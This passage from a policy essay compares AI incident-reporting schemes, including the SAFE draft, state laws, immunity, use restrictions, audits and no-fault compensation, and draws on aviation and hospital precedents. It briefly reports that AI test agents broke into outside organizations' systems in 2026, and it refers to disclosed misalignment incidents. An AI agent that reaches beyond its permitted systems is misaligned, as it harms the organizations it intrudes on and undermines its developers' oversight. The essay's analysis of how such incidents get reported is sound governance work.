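1. Members tell affected organizations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reported a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
2. They send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
3. They publish preliminary findings within 30 days, when appropriate.
4. They describe what they have fixed within 90 days.

OpenAI took weeks to notify the government of the Australian breaches, which would clearly have broken the first rule. The third rule is much weaker because it is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company worried about a lawsuit could cite legal constraints for as long as the lawsuit lasted.

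Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when it published the draft, so SAFE wouldn't have applied to the companies whose models prompted it. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that in September OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents. OpenAI can change this framework because it wrote the rules itself.

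The draft offers no formal legal protection to members that report. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But Nvidia helped write the draft, and companies risk nothing by supporting a draft. Their lawyers may object once there is a real incident to report.

SAFE members would also have to preserve prompts, credentials and records of what an agent did. Both investigators and plaintiffs need this evidence. Because SAFE is a private agreement, it can't prevent a court from ordering a member to produce its records.

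Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former UN official, objected on CircleID that SAFE has no public, noncommercial body like NASA to receive reports. The Linux Foundation promised that no single company or part of the industry would control the findings, but governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers." Accascina also worried that members would keep the lessons to themselves, whereas NASA opens its database and safety bulletins to every pilot. Accascina wants SAFE to publish its lessons by default, and doesn't want the company involved to decide alone whether publishing them is safe.

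SAFE was still a request for comments in early September 2026, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open*. No later version appears to be public.

### Comparing the rules

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU | SAFE draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force | Open for comments |
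| Near misses | Only some deception by models | Only some deception by models | Only some deception by models | No | Some |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code | 4 business days |
| Who gets the report | Emergency services office | Office in the financial regulator | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office | SAFE |
| Immunity or use restriction | None | None | None apparent | None apparent | None |
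| Largest fine for silence | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of revenue or €15 million | None announced |
| Public information | Annual summary from 2027 | Annual summary from 2028 | Annual summary from 2029 in an earlier text | No routine sharing by developers | Preliminary findings, when appropriate |

### How much of aviation's bargain is here

Supporters of SAFE compare it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but the comparison is loose. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the software surrounding an AI agent could serve as its "flight recorder." Flight recorders are mainly used to investigate accidents, whereas NASA's system depends on people voluntarily reporting their own mistakes.

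The state laws have more in common with Denmark's system, since they also require reporting, penalize failure to report and keep reports from the public. Their confidentiality is weaker, though, because several agencies may see a report with the company's name on it. They also have no equivalent of Denmark's ban on prosecuting people over their own reports.

Three of California's four categories involve death, injury or catastrophe, and aviation wouldn't offer immunity for most of those events either. Aviation protects people who report near misses and minor incidents, which the state laws mostly don't require developers to report. An AI developer that stops a dangerous test in time usually has no legal duty to report it to these states and gets no legal protection if it does.

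Individual engineers also lack the protection that pilots have when they report their own mistakes. Suppose an engineer accidentally leaves a test agent connected to the internet. In California, a colleague in a covered job who reports the danger may be protected as a whistleblower. The engineer who admits the mistake may also be protected for speaking up, but the company can still argue that it fired the engineer for the mistake itself.

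## Ways to keep reports candid, compared

A reporting scheme can collect thousands of reports and still let reckless managers escape or leave victims in the dark. Three questions help to compare the options:

1. Does it bring in reports that people or companies would otherwise withhold?
2. Can regulators and courts still punish serious wrongdoing?
3. Do victims and the public learn what they need to know?

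To claim compensation, a victim needs to know that an AI system was involved, what it did and who ran it. The public needs to know what kinds of failure are happening and whether anyone has fixed them, but it rarely needs the name of an engineer who made an honest mistake.

### When companies have their own reasons to report

Reports of some failures need little legal protection because everyone gains from hearing about them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advised California's governor that reporting systems may work better when reporters share an interest in reducing the risk, or when the systems offer safe harbors or other incentives. For example, if a phrase makes every company's chatbot reveal private data, each developer wants to hear about it from the others.

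If a developer has ignored its own engineers' warnings, however, a full account would benefit its rivals and the public but harm only the developer. Safe harbors and penalties matter most in cases like this.

Bommasani and colleagues based their view on other fields, including evidence that few people report bad reactions to vaccines even when required to. They suggested requiring developers to report a narrow set of harms, letting users report voluntarily, and widening the rules later. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, also wants to make reporting mandatory for deaths and disruptions to critical infrastructure and voluntary for near misses. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a narrow set of incidents but gives them no safe harbor.

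Bommasani and colleagues also suggested that developers could be exempt from mandatory reporting if they test their models thoroughly before release and publish a summary. The 2026 intrusions count against such an exemption because they happened during tests.

### A recipient that can't punish anyone

An engineer will probably speak more freely to someone who can't fine the company or end the engineer's career. That person can ask questions, remove the names and look for patterns. NASA collects reports this way from American pilots, few of whom had reported to the FAA's own program before NASA took over.

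Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote two proposals for collecting reports in their online overview of AI incident reporting. In 2020 Miles Brundage and colleagues suggested that a neutral third party sign a nondisclosure agreement with each developer, then collect and anonymize its incident reports. In 2023 Kris Shrishak proposed a voluntary system for reporting near misses that would give each reporter a receipt, which they could later show to a regulator to receive limited immunity from fines.

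A reporting body with no power to punish can still fail if people don't trust it. American hospitals can send their analyses of errors to patient safety organizations, which can't punish them. These organizations can pass the data to a national database, and a contractor removes identifying details before the federal health department (HHS) sees the data. But HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the department's inspector general, contains accounts of hospitals that still feared punishment by the department.

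In 2022 only 3 of 44 organizations that worked with hospitals sent data to the database, which received about 200,000 reports. One organization says it alone collects 500,000 a year. Fear only partly explains the low participation, since the database also accepts only one format and offers little useful analysis in return. The agency in charge has since clarified how it protects and uses the data, and in March 2026 HHS OIG marked its recommendation to do so as implemented. It is too early to tell whether this has convinced hospitals.

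When companies report incidents to an independent recipient, regulators can still punish them using evidence found elsewhere. But the recipient can't force companies to report. Trout and colleagues doubt that any voluntary system will persuade developers to share near misses that could damage their reputations.

### Confidential reports, published lessons

The recipient of a report can keep it secret and publish only the lesson. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers could report to the government in confidence and agencies could share anonymized findings with other developers. The best evidence for secrecy comes from Denmark, where the number of aviation reports fell by half after a law forced their release.

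Removing names works less well for AI than for aviation. Many pilots could have made any given mistake, but only a few companies train the most capable models. If a bulletin had said that a developer's test agents had broken into a platform for sharing AI models, readers would have had only a few companies to suspect. The report's recipient could make the bulletin vaguer, but that would make it less useful. Experts told HHS OIG that the national patient safety database mostly produces high-level trends, which may not be detailed enough to help hospitals.

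Secrecy can also leave victims uninformed. If a hiring model wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants, none of them will learn from a bulletin about "an error in a screening product" that they have a claim. A confidential scheme therefore needs a separate duty to notify the people harmed. Anthropic did something similar in July 2026, when it contacted the organizations its models had broken into before publishing an account that didn't name them.

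### Protecting the report but not the facts

Use restrictions, which keep safety reports out of lawsuits or prosecutions, can cover either the report or the facts behind it. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records. The agent's logs and an engineer's earlier email warning about it exist whether or not anyone reports the incident. The developer's safety team then writes an analysis concluding that the agent should have needed a person's approval to delete anything. A rule that protects the report keeps that analysis out of court, while one that protects the facts would also keep out the logs and the email.

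The US Patient Safety Act of 2005 (42 U.S.C. § 299b-22) protects the error analyses that hospitals prepare for and send to patient safety organizations. A patient's lawyer can't obtain such an analysis, and regulators and professional disciplinary bodies can't use it against the hospital or its staff. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly leaks an analysis that identifies the hospital or its staff faces a fine of up to $10,000.

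The act doesn't protect medical records, bills, other original documents or information that exists separately from the reporting system, so a hospital can't hide a damaging record by sending a copy to a patient safety organization. A judge can also read a protected analysis in private and release it to a criminal court if it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is the only reasonable source of that evidence.

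Aviation has a similar rule. Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board report on an accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2010) distinguishes this report, which gives the board's view of the probable cause, from a "factual accident report", which contains the results of the investigator's work. Courts can admit at most the factual portions, according to CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court*.

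Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a federal court enforced the rule, excluding a board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. The rule can help the companies that victims are suing. After a United Airlines jet crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, the plaintiffs wanted to use the board's report at trial. The court's opinion in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991) records that United and General Electric, which had made the engines, asked the judge to exclude it.

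Courts and victims can accept protection for an analysis more readily than protection for the facts because they lose less. The habits of data-breach lawyers suggest that the developer might never have written the analysis without protection, so the victim may be no worse off. The logs and the email would have existed anyway, and hiding them would take away evidence the victim could have used. A judge or jury also needs the facts to reach a verdict, but can do without an investigator's opinion about the cause.

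*Drawing the Line*, Hudson's paper on safety reporting in Dutch aviation, quotes an international rule that protects cockpit recordings and statements that witnesses give to investigators. A country can release them for other purposes only if its judicial authorities decide that the benefit outweighs the damage to future investigations. The test is flexible, but a witness can't know in advance how the authorities will apply it.

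The facts of an AI incident may not be enough to show why it happened. Trout and colleagues explain that working out why an agent failed can mean running its prompts again on the underlying model and checking the data used to adjust it, which a developer can do far more easily than a victim. A separate factual report, like the one used in aviation, could partly solve this problem. An independent investigator could write it for victims to use in court, while the developer's own analysis stayed protected.

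The main weakness of use restrictions is uncertainty about what they protect. In a Pennsylvania case reported by MedCity News, a hospital claimed that the Patient Safety Act protected a doctor's report of an event and an analysis of its root cause, but three judges disagreed. *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All* (Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville, 2024) argues that courts often misunderstand the act. HHS OIG found that state courts interpret it in conflicting ways and that some hospitals avoid patient safety organizations because they don't trust the protection. Rulings that give patients access to useful documents can therefore discourage other hospitals from writing them.

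Restrictions on how reports can be used can also shield too much information. Patient safety advocates told HHS OIG that hospitals may be reporting some events only to keep the details from families. OIG didn't establish whether this happens.

There is also no good evidence that the act has made patients safer. By 2019 over half of acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and nearly all of those found it valuable. But 25% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in 2018, compared with 27% in 2008. These figures give little reason to expect dramatic results from a similar law for AI, though they aren't a test of the legal protection, since many other things affect patients' safety.

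### Immunity for people who make mistakes

Limited immunity goes further by promising not to punish people who report on time, unless their conduct was serious enough to be excluded. The American, Danish and Dutch aviation systems use some version of this, and Hudson describes a similar one in South Korea. The best evidence that it works is that American near-miss reports fell 86% after the FAA withdrew immunity.

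The weakness of this approach is that people can't always tell whether they qualify for protection. Exclusions typically cover crimes or gross negligence, and Hudson asks who can decide that an act was criminal before anyone has investigated it. An ordinary mistake can also look reckless to someone who knows how badly things turned out.

Hudson proposed that Dutch prosecutors and the aviation industry jointly draw up a public list of unacceptable acts. It would contain acts that people can recognize as wrong at the time, whatever happens next, such as sabotage, flying drunk or using the wrong tools when the right ones are at hand. Everything else would be immune, and people would have to report it. The two sides could revise the list as they learned from reports, but couldn't apply new entries to past conduct.

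An AI version might list faking a safety test, switching off a monitor to meet a deadline, or leaving an agent running after learning that it was attacking a real system. The list would need frequent revision because the technology changes quickly. Developers would want it to be short, so prosecutors or victims' representatives would need enough expertise to argue with them.

Companies can't create this immunity by themselves. According to a study of airports published by the National Academies Press, an organization can protect people who report, but only as far as the law allows.

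### Discounts for companies that come forward

For companies, a reduced penalty is usually better than full immunity, as the research on state environmental laws suggested. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, for example, reduces penalties.

But a discount on fines doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a violation would bring a $10 million fine and $3 million in payments to victims, and that a company that hides it has a 40% chance of being caught. Suppose also that a use restriction would cut those payments to $2 million by making lawsuits harder to win.

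| The company's choice | Expected fine | Expected payments to victims | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide the violation | $4 million | $1.2 million | $5.2 million |
| Report it for a 75% discount | $2.5 million | $3 million | $5.5 million |
| Report it for the discount, with a use restriction | $2.5 million | $2 million | $4.5 million |

With the discount alone, hiding the violation is slightly cheaper for the company than reporting it, but adding the use restriction makes reporting cheaper. The victims also do better, receiving $2 million instead of an expected $1.2 million, even though the restriction weakens their lawsuits. These results depend on the numbers. If the company would have reported anyway, the restriction costs its victims $1 million with no benefit.

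People disagree about whether reporting makes lawsuits more likely. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, told Bloomberg Government that it could. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a company could use its record of reporting incidents and making improvements to show that it had acted reasonably. Neither cited data. Jeanmarie's argument works best for companies that acted on what they learned, because a record of incidents that a company reported but did not act on is evidence of negligence.

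Penalty discounts can also draw reports of mostly minor violations, as the Audit Policy did. AI developers might report late paperwork to get a discount but not disclose dangerous tests.

### Making silence riskier

Concealment penalties easily pass the accountability test, and the conviction of Uber's former security chief shows that they can reach individuals as well as companies. Their effect on candor is less certain, because a duty to report often isn't enough. HHS OIG found that hospitals reported significantly fewer harm events than regulators expected them to report. As in the earlier disclosure model, a penalty has little effect on a company that doesn't expect to be caught.

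However, people may still report accidents where safety rules are enforced. Probst and Estrada, cited in the airport study, found that workers whose supervisors enforced safety rules had fewer accidents and reported all of them. Where workers saw a poor safety climate or lax enforcement, more than three accidents went unreported for each one they reported. This doesn't prove that enforcement causes reporting, because well-run workplaces may simply be good at both.

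Whistleblower protection lets employees report what their company won't. The Patient Safety Act, for example, bars hospitals from firing staff or refusing to promote them for reporting a safety problem in good faith. Staff can sue to recover their jobs and lost pay. There is little direct evidence of how many reports such rules bring in. In 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for a right to warn about dangers, which suggests that some felt unable to speak.

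Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower laws cover only violations of the law, but an AI company can do something dangerous that breaks only its own safety policy. They also ask whether protection should extend to contractors. Irregular, an outside firm, helped run the systems in the tests behind Anthropic's July disclosure. Its staff could have seen the problem too, but a law limited to a developer's employees would not have protected them.

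The engineer who caused a near miss may be the only person who knows about it. Whistleblower protection may not cover the mistake itself, so that engineer also needs immunity.

Outside detection depends least on anyone's willingness to confess. Auditors check a company's records, which the law bars the company from deleting. Outside checks can find much of the harm that internal reporting misses. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* compared harm found by OIG's reviewers with what hospitals' incident systems had recorded, and the hospitals had missed 49% of it. Staff may not have recognized many of these events as harm, so even complete immunity might not have led them to file reports.

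Trout and colleagues explain that AI agents can also fail unnoticed, because an agent may seem to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. They want companies to keep records of near misses, model versions and the tools agents use. They also suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would give companies a financial reason to write down the cause of an accident rather than avoid a written report.

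Audits are expensive, and auditors may go easy on a company that pays them. They can find only what the logs contain, and logs of users' conversations raise privacy problems. Reading incident reports also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency's mandatory reporting program will cost billions of dollars over ten years.

### Paying victims without proving fault

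Under no-fault compensation, a victim has to show that an AI system caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. In return, the victim generally can't sue for ordinary damages. New Zealand's scheme for injured patients works this way.

No-fault compensation should make admitting a mistake less frightening, since who pays no longer depends on the admission. But there is little evidence that it makes people more candid. The US no-fault program for vaccine injuries shields manufacturers and the people who give vaccines from most lawsuits, yet Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance with the rules for reporting vaccine reactions. Busy doctors who doubt that a vaccine caused a symptom may not report it even when they have nothing to fear.

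No-fault schemes can also weaken the incentive to be careful. A flat tax on each dose pays for the American vaccine program, so a manufacturer's contribution doesn't depend on its safety record. An AI fund could charge a developer more each time it compensated that developer's victims. Even then, people who never learned that an AI system had harmed them wouldn't apply. A fund that replaced lawsuits would also remove one of the few ways to force a company to hand over its documents.

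### Two cases under a combined scheme

None of these options passes all three tests by itself, but lawmakers could combine them. Imagine a country with these rules:

1. An independent body receives near-miss reports, removes the names and publishes the lessons.
2. People who report their own honest mistakes have immunity. A public list says which acts don't qualify.
3. Courts can't use the safety analysis in a report, but logs, emails and warnings to managers remain available as evidence.
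4. Companies must report serious harm to a regulator and tell the victims. Prompt, complete reports reduce the fine, and concealment adds a much larger one.
5. Companies must keep their logs, and outside auditors check samples of them.
6. A fund pays victims quickly and recovers the money from the company if it was at fault. Victims can still sue for anything the fund doesn't cover.

In the first case, an engineer is testing an agent that pays invoices and forgets to disconnect it from a customer's real bank account. Overnight, the agent tries to transfer $4 million. The bank's limit blocks the payment, and only the engineer notices the attempt in the logs.

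In the second case, a company is preparing to launch a chatbot that advises patients on their medicines. Two engineers warn in writing that it sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms. An executive reads the warning, understands it and launches anyway to beat a competitor. Two months later a patient follows the chatbot's advice, takes far too much of a drug and dies.

| | The blocked payment | The death |
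| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is safe from punishment | The engineer | The two engineers who gave the warning, and anyone who made an honest error in the software |
| Who can face punishment | Nobody, unless someone hides or deletes the record | The executive and the company |
| What the people affected learn | The customer learns that a test reached its account | The family learns what the chatbot advised and that the company had a warning |
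| What the public learns | How test agents can end up with access to real accounts, with no names | The company's name, the cause, the ignored warning and the fix |

In the first case, nobody else has noticed the mistake, so without the scheme the engineer has little reason to admit it. With immunity, the engineer can explain that the company's standard test setup leaves real accounts connected unless someone changes a setting. The independent body can then warn other developers that use the same setup. The company may retrain the engineer but may not dismiss or demote anyone for the mistake. The immunity wouldn't apply if the engineer had knowingly switched off a safety check to finish early.

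In the case of the death, the engineers' warning must stay available as evidence even if the company attaches a copy to its report, as it would under the Patient Safety Act. Otherwise a company could encourage engineers to send every warning through the protected channel, leaving the family unable to prove that managers knew. The third rule therefore excludes warnings to managers from protection. A company might respond by discouraging written warnings, so engineers would also need a way to warn the regulator directly.

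Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a reckless company deserves a discount for reporting a death promptly. Suppose the fine is $20 million, a prompt report reduces it to $15 million, and hiding the death adds $30 million to the full fine if it is discovered. Leaving lawsuits aside, reporting is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is above 30%, or above 40% without the discount. The discount therefore changes the decision only when the chance is between 30% and 40%, and good audits could push it well above that. People who put accountability first could reasonably refuse the discount in a country with strong audits, but where audits are weak, refusing it could mean that the victim's family never finds out what happened.

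### Would an angry public accept this?

Nobody appears to have asked the public whether it would accept immunity for AI companies or their staff in exchange for telling the truth. Stein-Perlman and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 76% strongly agreed that leading AI companies should report accidents and near misses to governments and each other. But immunity wasn't part of that question, and experts may be less angry than the public.

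In the 1990s, South Africa made a similar bargain over far worse acts, offering amnesty to people who fully disclosed politically motivated crimes from the apartheid era. More than 7,000 people applied, and the commission running the process refused most of them. Relatives of murdered activists, including Steve Biko's family, challenged the law, partly because amnesty also took away their right to sue, but they lost in 1996. Their objection is a reason to let victims of AI systems keep their right to sue even when the state gives up some of its power to punish.

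Denmark's parliament voted unanimously to protect people in aviation who report their own mistakes, so politicians can accept such a bargain. But the Danish law excluded accidents. Forgiving an engineer for a blocked payment is similarly easy, since nobody was hurt. Immunity for the executive in the chatbot case would probably provoke outrage, and the combined scheme doesn't offer it.

Hudson suspects that politicians and the media may want retribution more than victims do, and says that in medicine, what doctors do after an error often angers people more than the error itself. If so, a prompt explanation might calm some of the anger. But the surveys described earlier found that many people want to punish even machines, which suggests that the desire for punishment doesn't depend entirely on a cover-up. Hudson wants society to decide before an accident happens how much punishment to give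 up, because people decide emotionally afterwards. In AI, the intrusions of 2026 have already angered some people, but a death would make the decision much harder.

Keeping near-miss reports confidential may be the hardest part of the scheme to defend. If a patient died and journalists discovered that the independent body had received five reports of the same fault without naming the company, the public would blame the scheme along with the developer. The rules could reduce this risk by requiring the body to name a product if its developer hasn't fixed a dangerous fault by a deadline. Some developers would then report less, but the public would have a better reason to trust the scheme.

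| Option | Does it bring in withheld reports? | Can serious wrongdoing be punished? | Do victims and the public learn enough? | Main way it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent recipient | Yes, in aviation | Yes, using other evidence | Lessons only | People don't trust it, or companies don't take part |
| Confidentiality with published lessons | Probably | Yes, if regulators have other evidence | The public learns lessons; victims need separate notice | Readers can guess the company, or the lessons are too vague |
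| Use restriction | Perhaps, if courts apply it predictably | Yes, if it covers only the analysis | They get the facts but not the explanation | Courts disagree about what it covers |
| Limited immunity with exclusions | Yes, for near misses and minor events | Yes, if the exclusions are clear | Only if someone publishes the lessons | People can't tell whether they qualify |
| Reduced penalties for self-disclosure | Sometimes, mostly for minor violations | Yes, but less severely | Only if the regulator publishes or notifies | Lawsuits cost more than the discount saves |
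| Concealment penalties | Only if discovery is likely | Yes | Depends on who must receive the report | Companies avoid looking for failures |
| Whistleblower protection | Probably, but there is little direct evidence | Yes | Sometimes | It may not cover contractors or people's own mistakes |
| Audits and log retention | They find failures that nobody reports | Yes | Only if auditors' findings reach them | High cost, missing logs or auditors who go easy |
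| No-fault compensation | Little evidence | Yes, if separate penalties remain | Victims get money but may not get an explanation | It weakens the incentive to be careful |
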